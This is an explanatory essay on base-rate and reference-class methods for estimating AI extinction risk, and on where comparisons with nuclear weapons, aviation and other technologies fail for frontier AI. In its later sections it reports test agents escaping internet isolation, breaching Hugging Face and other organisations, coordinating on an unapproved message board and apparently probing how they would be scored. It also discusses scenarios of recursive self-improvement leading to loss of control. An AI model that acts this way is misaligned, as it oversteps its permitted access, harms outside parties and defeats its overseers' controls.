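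*p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1)

The average value of *p* under this prior is *a* / (*a* + *b*). If the inventions are independent, the chance that *n* of them in a row prove harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Multiplying the prior by this chance adds *n* to *b* and leaves *a* unchanged, so the average after seeing the record is

*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

A common choice is to set both *a* and *b* to 0.5, which statisticians call the Jeffreys prior. The estimate is then 0.5 / (*n* + 1). In effect, the forecaster adds one imaginary invention to the record and counts it as half a catastrophe. For ten harmless inventions, the estimate is 0.5 / 11, or 4.5%.

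Another reasonable choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Here *a* and *b* are both 1, and the estimate is 1 / (*n* + 2), or 8.3% for ten harmless inventions. More harmless cases shrink both estimates, but the uniform prior's estimate remains about twice the Jeffreys prior's. After 1,000 harmless inventions, the estimates are 0.10% and 0.05%. If the record contained five catastrophes in 100 cases, the estimates would be proportionally much closer, at 5.9% and 5.4%, because the forecaster would have actual catastrophes to learn from.

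Someone who started out much less worried would barely change their estimate after the ten harmless inventions. Setting *a* to 0.5 and *b* to 499.5 gives a starting risk of 0.1%, which the ten inventions lower only to 0.098%. A short record with no catastrophes can rule out very high risks, but it cannot distinguish a 5% risk from a 0.1% risk.

The Jeffreys prior can mislead when a larger record exists. The French utility EDF has operated for 2,000 reactor-years without a large release. With the Jeffreys prior, that record gives an estimate of 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, which is higher than the worldwide rate of 1 in 10,000. EDF looks more dangerous than average, despite its perfect record, because the prior doesn't include what happened at other reactors. A forecaster should build the wider record into the prior wherever there is one.

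An upper bound avoids the choice of prior. We can ask how high the risk would have to be for ten harmless cases to be a 1-in-100 piece of luck. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.01 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*)

which is 37% for ten cases.

The 37% bound describes how surprising the record would be at a given risk. It doesn't mean there is a 99% chance that the risk is below 37%, although Freitas-Groff, who uses both formulas, labels the bound a "99th percentile" in his tables. To find the probability that the risk is below some level, we again need a prior. With the Jeffreys prior, there is a 99% chance that the risk is below about 28%.

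### Counting threatening inventions

Freitas-Groff wanted a starting estimate of the chance that AI more capable than people would cause human extinction. One of his comparison classes was past inventions that someone at the time could reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did, so he used the Jeffreys prior, and the result depended on how he counted.

He went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those he could imagine leading to a catastrophe on that scale. His figures imply about 91 inventions, which gives a 0.5% chance of extinction within ten years of a threatening invention. Grouping similar inventions left ten categories and raised the estimate to 4.5%. For a third count, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies people plausibly describe as extinction risks, and assumed that a similar share of past inventions would have seemed as threatening.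 That implies seven or eight inventions and an estimate of 5.9%.

The highest estimate is eleven times the lowest, although both use the same historical record. The grouped count is easier to defend than the count of 91. The formula treats every invention as a separate test, but two explosives that work in the same way are closer to one test than two, so counting them separately makes the record look more reassuring than it is.

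Freitas-Groff thinks estimates of this kind should serve as an upper limit, since they leave out everything else we know, including that people have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. He therefore compared them with estimates from other classes. His main results for the fifty years after superhuman AI arrives are:

| Comparison class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Other species after a more capable species appears | 6.7% | 0.5% |
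| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered disease | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All his classes combined | 3.8% | 0.03% |

The combined row also includes two classes that he considers much less informative. One is defects in consumer products, where the estimates run from almost zero to 58.5%, the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years. The other is accidents involving existing AI systems, from which he extrapolates to an accident that kills 8 billion people. None of the curves he tried fitted the accident data well enough to pass a statistical test, so those extrapolations deserve very little weight.

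These estimates all assume that superhuman AI exists. To get the chance of extinction by a particular date, we would have to multiply them by the chance that someone builds it early enough.

### What happened to other species

Many people who worry about AI point out that humans are cleverer than other animals, which have often done badly as a result. Freitas-Groff tried to quantify this. About half of very large land animal species and about a third of large and medium-sized mammal species died out as humans spread around the world. On current trends, about 16% of all mammal species could disappear within a century.

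Humans are in this class because they caused extinctions, which breaks the rule against choosing cases by their outcome. Freitas-Groff corrects for this by including other intelligent animals. There are eight species of great ape, and as far as he knows only humans have wiped out other species on a large scale, so he divides the 50% loss of large animals by eight to get 6.3%. If the class is all of the roughly 450 primate species, the figure falls to 0.1%. He also includes mammals that people introduced to islands. Each introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, but introduced plant-eaters had no measurable effect.

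The argument for this class is that most worries about superhuman AI are worries about intelligence in general. If intelligent beings tend to take what they need regardless of their neighbours, we should see signs of it in animals. But intelligence alone doesn't seem to be enough to give one species control over another. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who observes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

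Steinhardt's account helps explain why humans caused so many extinctions. Most predators do not wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve better defences and the predators starve when food becomes scarce. Humans arrived in places where animals had never met them, and ate so many different things that they could wipe out one species and live on others. Fewer large animals died out in Africa, where they had evolved alongside people. The comparison with AI is therefore more worrying if AI systems gain power suddenly and do not depend on people than if people have time to adapt while AI systems still need them.

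Another weakness is that a fifty-year estimate requires an assumption about how quickly AI would act, since humans took tens of thousands of years to wipe out the large animals. Freitas-Groff divides the weight between two assumptions. One is that AI acts at the pace of a biological species and so causes almost no extinctions in fifty years. The other is that its pace depends on how much computation it performs, in which case it could do in fifty years everything humans have done in their history. We can't determine from animal evidence which assumption is right. His document also gives two averages for this class, 6.7% in the summary and 8.2% in the detailed section, but the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty about speed.

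Besides extinction, he estimates what share of the resources now available to people AI might end up controlling, and gets averages of roughly 16% to 26%. For this estimate he also compares AI with governments and companies, because they combine many people's intelligence and control a large part of the economy. These figures are much higher than his extinction estimates because a species can take over land without killing everything that lived there. They are less reliable, however, because they mix shares of land and wealth with the probability that an invention transforms society. One of the averages used to calculate them, a forecast of AI's share of the economy, is also lower than the lowest estimate it is meant to summarise.

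### How to average estimates that differ a thousandfold

The last row of the table contains two estimates of the same risk, and one is more than 100 times the other only because they use different averaging methods. Suppose three classes give estimates of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. Their arithmetic mean is 3.4%, and their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.1%. The largest estimate almost completely determines the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean falls in the middle of the range when we count in powers of ten.

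If exactly one of the three classes is the right guide to AI and we don't know which, we should use the arithmetic mean. There is a one-in-three chance that the risk is 10%, and that possibility adds 3.3 percentage points to the mean. The geometric mean makes more sense if the three numbers are rough guesses at the same quantity by three people, because it gives a single wild guess less influence. Comparison classes seem closer to the first case, since the species class and the asteroid class are rival accounts of what AI is like.

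Another problem with the geometric mean is that it becomes zero if any estimate is zero. Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the next smallest estimate, and that choice also affects the result.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates objects to relying on any average when the inputs are uncertain by several powers of ten. He calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control, but prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That describes what the world is probably like, but the arithmetic mean is more useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because most of the expected deaths occur in the less likely worlds where the risk is high.

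### Nobody can observe a past extinction

Anyone who counts the past inventions that caused human extinction will find zero, whether the risk was high or low, because nobody would be here to count if one had killed everyone. Several philosophers, including Nick Bostrom, have argued that such a record could make the risk look much lower than it is.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, tested how much this matters for natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes. They started with the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural events had a constant chance *μ* of wiping us out each year, the chance of surviving for *t* years would be

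*e*^(−*μt*)

where *e* is about 2.718. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, we would have had a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower than that. Counting from the first members of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, gives a stricter limit of 1 in 870,000 at the 10% level.

They then allowed for the possibility that only lucky species survive long enough to do this calculation. In their models, a species has to develop something such as language or science before it can study its own past. Suppose this normally takes a million years, but natural disasters typically wipe out a species within a thousand. The few species that developed science in time would look back on a history of only about a thousand years. We look back on 200,000 years, so our record is still evidence against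 a high risk. When science depends on a single chance event, correcting for luck changes the limits by less than a factor of two.

The correction becomes large only if science almost never appears early. In the extreme case, every species needs exactly 200,000 years to develop science, so any species that can estimate its extinction risk must have survived that long, and its survival is no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. If the timing could vary that much between groups of humans, it was probably not fixed for the species.

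The limits also agree with records that our survival is less likely to have biased. Related human species typically lasted between 600,000 and a million years, and mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years.

The calculation covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined throughout our history, so it puts no limit on the risk from new technology. Nuclear weapons have existed for just 81 years. Even a 2.8% chance of extinction every year would leave a 10% chance of surviving that long, so our survival since 1945 rules out very little. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis to show how much higher the modern risk could be. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the lower of those odds implies a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction for that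 year alone, more than four times the most cautious limit they give for all natural dangers together.

Their results are still useful when a modern danger has a natural counterpart. For example, someone who claims that natural disease has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity each year has to explain how modern life made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it was for our ancestors.

Thomas (2024) goes further in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* and argues that the record needs essentially no correction, because two effects cancel out. Suppose each large asteroid strike has a 10% chance of ending all life. Planets where life survives will tend to have had fewer strikes than average, so counting past strikes on such a planet seems to underestimate the danger. But life is also more likely to survive where strikes are rare, so our survival is evidence that they are rare.

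A short calculation shows why. The chance of having *k* strikes and surviving them all is

(chance of *k* strikes at a given rate) × 0.9^*k*

To estimate the rate, we compare how well different rates explain what we see. If we see three past strikes, the second factor is 0.9^3, or about 0.73, whatever the rate is. It lowers the likelihood of every candidate rate by the same proportion, so the best estimate is the same as if the strikes had been harmless.

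The remaining disagreement is about whether our own existence counts as evidence. A well-known example from the philosopher John Leslie favours Thomas. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, and all of them miss. He could not have observed being shot dead, but his survival is still good evidence that they meant to miss.

Forecasters can avoid most of this dispute by choosing a lower threshold, such as the death of 1% of humanity. People would have survived a catastrophe of that size and known about it, so survivorship is no reason to distrust Steinhardt's finding that technology has not yet caused one. However, we cannot infer much about extinction from that finding.

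### Can people just pick the class they like?

Critics of comparison classes complain of "reference-class tennis", in which one side compares AI to a new species, the other compares it to the many inventions people wrongly feared, and neither can win the argument. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that the exercise at least shows what each side has to believe. For instance, his estimates are alarming mainly to people who take the comparison with other species seriously.

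Weighting the classes makes this reply more precise. Suppose two people use the same two classes, the species class at 6.7% and the class of known extinction threats at 0.005%. One gives them equal weight and gets 3.4%. The other gives the species class a weight of 10% and gets 0.7%. Their estimates differ by a factor of five, even though the probabilities from the two classes differ more than a thousandfold. To reach an estimate as low as 0.01%, a sceptic would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the species comparison is wrong, and few arguments about unfamiliar technology justify that much confidence.

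However, anyone can abuse this arithmetic by adding a frightening class and insisting that it deserves some weight, which raises the average. The selection rules in "How to choose which technologies to compare" are the only protection, since a class should get weight only if it shares the causal path to catastrophe.

### Can a base rate end the argument?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, objects in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* to people who say "outside view" to cut off debate, as if anyone who kept discussing the details were making a mistake. He accepts that evidence can settle a question, for example when researchers have repeated an experiment that addresses it directly and found a large effect each time, but nobody has evidence like that about superhuman AI.

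Freitas-Groff agrees that a base rate should start the conversation and not end it. He recommends adjusting it with odds:

new odds = old odds × how many times more likely the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not

Suppose we start with a 4% risk of catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 24. We then observe AI behavior that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The odds become 3 to 24, or 1 to 8, which is a risk of 11%. If the behavior were instead three times as likely when no catastrophe is coming, the risk would fall from 4% to 1.4%.

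Writing the adjustment down this way forces people to say how strong they think their evidence is. It also exposes double counting. Someone who starts from the species class and then raises the estimate because AI would be more intelligent than people has used the same argument twice, since intelligence was the reason for choosing that class.

### Does any class fit AI extinction?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject using such probabilities as a basis for government decisions. They accept that no event has a perfect comparison class and that the problem is "a matter of degree, not kind". An insurer who switches between reasonable classes of drivers might change the estimated risk of an accident by 20%, which is tolerable. But they think extinction from AI is so unlike any past event that no class can justify a probability.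 They argue that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They contrast AI with asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests help astronomers estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, we have neither a long series of smaller events that follow the same law nor a theory that connects the steps.

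Relying on expert judgement doesn't solve the problem, because experts disagree so widely. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with an excellent record on other questions put it at 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also show why we cannot use forecasters' past accuracy to decide whom to believe about very small risks. They consider two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never reports anything below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Their forecasts would be identical for nearly every event. To be reasonably sure which forecaster was better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method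 and about a trillion under another. A forecaster who greatly exaggerates rare dangers could therefore keep an excellent reputation.

This is a convincing argument against quoting a single probability of extinction as if someone had measured it. It does not show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, and elsewhere they argue that AI is a normal technology, a view discussed in "Where the comparisons fail for frontier AI". But if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would do more harm than good. They reply that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom. That is a claim about what governments owe their citizens, and someone who thinks developers should have to prove their products safe would reject it.

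Their complaint about the classes is also too broad. The history of mammals can't be used to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI, but the species class is meant for estimating what would happen to us if someone did. That estimate may be poor, for the reasons given above. Still, a forecaster can estimate the two parts separately and be more confident about one than the other.

A government can sometimes act sensibly without settling on a number, by working out how high the risk would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost:

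break-even risk = cost of the precaution ÷ (cost of the catastrophe × share of the risk it removes)

A precaution that would halve the risk and cost one-thousandth as much as the catastrophe is worth taking if the risk is above 0.2%. The risk is well above that under the species and invention classes and well below it under the class of known threats, so people who disagree about the classes will disagree about the precaution. If it cost only one hundred-thousandth as much as the catastrophe, the break-even risk would be 0.002%, and the arithmetic mean of every class in the table would be high enough to justify the precaution.

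The calculation stops working if we treat extinction as infinitely bad, because any precaution with the slightest chance of helping would then be worth any price. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. They would rather governments chose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A cheap precaution that passes the break-even test in every class meets the first condition, and it meets the second if it also prevents ordinary accidents.

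## Where the comparisons fail for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some writers group it with nuclear weapons and others with electricity and the internet, and they reach opposite conclusions about what governments should do. Both groupings rest on real similarities, but frontier AI also differs from all of these technologies in ways that weaken the comparisons.

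### Strategic danger or normal technology

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that comparing AI with electricity or the printing press plays down the threat to national security. They class it with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which also add to a country's power and could kill huge numbers of people. Their main prediction is that if one country comes close to building superintelligence, rivals will sabotage the project, because they would otherwise face domination by whoever controlled the system, or disaster if nobody did. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. They also expect AI to help terrorists carry out attacks that only states could manage before, so they want governments to track AI chips much as they track uranium.

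The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" suggests a closer parallel with nuclear deterrence than history supports. Mutual assured destruction discourages a country from using weapons it already has, while sabotage would keep a country from building something new. The nuclear precedent for such sabotage is preventive attack. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed striking the Soviet Union before it grew stronger, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet worm later damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but neither target could answer with nuclear weapons. These few cases suggest that states sabotage weak rivals more readily than strong ones, so they offer little support for expecting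 a standoff between the United States and China.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also reject numerical estimates of extinction risk, defend the other classification in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI may transform society but expect this to take decades, because an invention has little effect until companies build products with it and other organisations change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

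Narayanan and Kapoor think AI accidents should be compared to nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not reactors, because a country that ran its reactors carelessly would mostly harm itself. They expect careless users of AI to mostly harm themselves too. However, they leave military AI out of their analysis, and military power is one of the main concerns of Hendrycks and colleagues, so the two sides are partly classifying different uses of the same technology.

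The AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may be slow to buy AI for predicting sepsis, but one survey found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly on their own initiative. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure adoption by hours of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Hours of use are a good guide to economic growth, but a single session may be enough for a bad decision or an attack.

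The economic evidence from 2026 has so far been closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable, although national averages can hide losses among particular groups. In May, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of jobs. But in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) did not accept their view of safety. He thinks AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that its developers did not foresee.

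The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* concedes that attackers, unlike companies, don't have to retrain staff and reorganise work before they gain much from AI. Slow adoption therefore offers no protection against misuse, and for that risk the paper's case depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to using donations as a test, because people often give to charity willingly. The result does not refute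 their prediction, but it makes it harder to believe that skilled people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that gradual effects would not by themselves put AI in a class with past technologies. This is right, because speed of adoption is only one of the properties that matter. Six others set AI apart from the technologies people compare it with.

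### Systems that act without instruction

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by operating a computer, routinely work out their own way of completing them and sometimes take steps that nobody authorised. An airliner or a bomb can malfunction, but it does neither of these things.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and the models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

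OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

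Anthropic similarly disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The tests were misconfigured, so these cases are weaker evidence that the models went beyond their instructions. They are closer to ordinary accidents in which staff connect the wrong equipment, although here the equipment could break into other people's computers.

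The OpenAI investigation was also narrow. METR and Redwood sent three people, who spent a total of six days at the company. OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They could therefore learn much more about how the agents behaved that week than about how often such behaviour occurs.

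A frontier AI system could choose a target itself to help it finish a task. The records for nuclear weapons and aircraft contain no case of a machine doing this, so the comparison with them fails here. This difference raises the risk estimate because it adds a path to harm that needs no attacker. An estimate that counts only the people who might misuse AI would omit that path.

The best reply is that engineers can contain a system even if they can't trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring what it does and building in automatic shutdowns. They also argue that a system that ignored its users' intentions would fail at minor tasks, so nobody would trust it with important ones. The July incident partly supports them. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails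 on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

But the incident counts against another part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Yet an unreleased OpenAI model harmed an outside company during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running an agent on a network is already a kind of deployment. If so, slow adoption by hospitals and factories gives no protection against this kind of harm, because developers run their newest models before anyone else does.

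### Models that people can copy

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it as often as they like. A government that loses track of a kilogram of plutonium can hope to recover it, because it can be in only one place, but a developer whose weights have leaked cannot know how many copies exist.

This only partly undermines the comparison with nuclear materials, because a model is useless without computers to run it. Sastry and colleagues (2024), whom Hatz cites, are among those who treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material. Chips are physical objects that come from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can count them. Hendrycks and colleagues want officials to monitor shipments, keep inventories and require chips to report their location.

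Counting chips becomes less useful as developers find ways to do more with fewer, whereas the amount of plutonium a bomb needs has not shrunk in this way. Suppose it takes 10,000 chips to train a dangerous model today, and the number halves every year. It would fall to about 310 after five years and about ten after ten years. An inspector could find 10,000 chips by looking for a large building with an enormous electricity supply, but ten chips would fit in a cupboard.

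Kapoor and Narayanan think that attempts to keep AI scarce will fail because, in their view, models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones, and foreign governments can catch up just as quickly. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, inspection and sometimes force, and was feasible only because bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium. Without such a bottleneck, governments would have to keep adding restrictions on open models and perhaps on the movement of researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues could accept all this and still value a delay of a few months, which may be enough to repair the most important systems before attackers get the same tools.

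Copying raises the estimated risk of misuse above what nuclear history would suggest, because more people could take part. The best reply to this disanalogy is that defenders have copies too, and the size of the increase depends on how they use them. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. These tools came to be used mainly for defense, because companies could examine their own systems more closely than outsiders could.

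Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this will work for power grids and water plants, which often run old software for years because operators cannot easily shut down the machinery to install patches. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Kapoor and Narayanan also regard schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended, but the two sides disagree about whether to spend the next few years restricting the tools or fixing the targets' defenses.

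### Uses without a fixed limit

An airliner's size, its fuel and what it hits limit the harm it can do. A general-purpose AI system has no such physical limit, because the harm depends on what people connect it to and ask it to do. The same model may write advertisements, search for flaws in software and advise on laboratory work. Hendrycks and colleagues add that superintelligence could speed up the invention of other weapons, including some nobody has thought of yet.

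Comparisons that rely on a known upper limit to harm, including those with aircraft and power reactors, fail for frontier AI because its upper limit is unknown. That limit may not be high, but a forecaster who uses the aviation record has to argue separately that AI could not do more harm than a plane crash.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reply, which is to assign the harm to the thing that causes it. They consider a terrorist's use of AI to plan a pathogen attack no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already online. On this approach, each use of AI has the same severity ceiling as the field it is used in. AI in a bank can do at most as much damage as bank failures can, and AI in a pathogen laboratory at most as much as a pathogen can.

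The approach works for uses that people have already identified, and it shows what to protect. It works less well when one system has many uses. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention the possibility of an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They regard such concentration as a bigger problem than AI accidents, and want many competing systems instead of a few dominant ones. That would reduce the harm from any one failure, but nobody can yet estimate how large the worst remaining failure could be.

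The harm could also build up without any single failure. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies handing more and more decisions to AI because competitors who do so work faster, until nobody can switch the systems off without wrecking the economy. Leaded petrol is a better comparison for this path than explosions are, because each step would look sensible to the people taking it. But leaded petrol had a replacement, and people still knew how to make cars that could use it, whereas they might no longer know how to do work they had left to AI for a generation.

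### Change that outruns the accident record

Airlines became safer because investigators could study a crash while the same type of aircraft was still flying. This is harder with AI, because developers may have replaced a model by the time anyone understands what went wrong with it.

METR publishes one of the few regular measures of how fast AI is improving. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the length of task that each model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. Since 2024, the length had doubled about every 89 days. If a measure doubles every *d* days, then over *t* days it grows by a factor of

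2^(*t* / *d*)

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX were 132 days apart, and regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second. In that time, METR's measure would grow by a factor of 2.8. Regulators who were equally slow with AI would be studying a system much less capable than those already in use.

In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had inflated the series' values for recent models by up to a quarter, and in May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure values above 16 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level, so the series cannot show whether the trend has continued. The values also describe tasks that a model completes only half the time, which is far from reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that tests favour tasks that are easy to score, which are rarely the hardest part of a job.

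Investigators faced the same problem after the July incident. OpenAI dated the start of the behaviour to May, more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such behaviour, including whether particular training runs encouraged it. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

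AI changes too fast for the comparison with aviation to hold. Anyone who expected AI to become safer the way flying did therefore has reason to raise their estimate of the risk. For everyone else, the fast change mainly widens the range of plausible estimates, because the safety record of last year's models, good or bad, is weak evidence about this year's.

The best reply is that accident records depend on how fast a technology is put into use, rather than how fast its capabilities improve. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not expand road tests until the cars had proved safe at each stage. Companies that rushed were punished. Cruise, for example, expanded aggressively, then lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, its more cautious competitor. If regulators control the pace of use for AI too, accident records will have time to build up however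 fast the models improve. But car companies need a licence to use public roads, while AI developers did not need one to run the tests that went wrong in July.

### AI that helps to build AI

AI systems already write software and run experiments for the companies that develop them, so progress in AI could speed up further progress. Reactors and pathogens do not do this kind of work. The comparison with every other technology in the record fails for the same reason, although engineers have long used computers to design better computers.

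Hendrycks and colleagues call AI research that proceeds without people "intelligence recursion". They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which its owners then copy 10,000 times. Together the copies would do the work of a million researchers. Even if large bottlenecks limited the speedup to tenfold, a decade of development would take a year, and people might be unable to check each new system before it built the next. They think losing control would then be the most likely outcome.

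Like an epidemic, the process dies out if each improvement in AI leads on average to less than one further improvement of the same size. If each leads to more than one, the improvements multiply until something else stops them, such as a shortage of chips. The AI Futures Project expects such a loop to begin within two to ten years of 2025 and to end in systems far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think it would produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles are outside the software. For example, a new drug still needs trials on patients, no matter how intelligent its designer is.

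In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. But Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in development.

These two findings are compatible. If AI took over a share *s* of the work and did it instantly, while the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of

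1 / (1 − *s*)

If AI does 26% of the work, the speed increases by a factor of only 1.35. AI would have to do half of the work to double the speed, and 90% to increase it tenfold. The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the tasks follow one another and that nobody uses the time saved to try more ideas. But it explains why automation could rise steeply for some time with little visible effect and then have a large one.

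For now, this difference leaves the estimate unsettled. A sustained doubling of the pace would be a reason to raise the estimate, especially if developers still could not explain incidents like the one in July. If the share of automated work kept rising but the pace did not increase, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the bottlenecks are elsewhere.

### No agreed demonstration of catastrophe

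The bombings of August 1945 proved that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Nothing comparable has happened with AI. The known incidents of 2026 damaged computer systems but did not kill large numbers of people, and experts disagree about whether these incidents were early signs of something worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe from AI that acts against its developers' intentions a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. Nuclear war is different, because the weapons exist and no measurement could show that the risk is zero.

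The distinction is useful, but we still have to decide what to do in the meantime. Astronomers could settle the question about YR4 by watching it from a safe distance. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of an intelligence recursion without risking the disaster itself. Research on weaker systems can help only if stronger ones fail in similar ways.

People also interpret the same incident differently, as they do with Cold War near misses. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and feared there might not be another. OpenAI concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend) as of security. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's outlook could call it a security failure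 in an unusually risky test, where people detected and stopped the harm. These readings imply different remedies, since better isolation would be enough only if security was the whole problem.

The comparison with nuclear weapons after 1945 fails because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, and so does the comparison with pathogens, which have killed millions. The absence of an AI catastrophe lowers the estimate of risk only slightly. Until recently, AI systems could not have caused one even if the pessimists were right, so pessimists and their critics would both have expected none so far.

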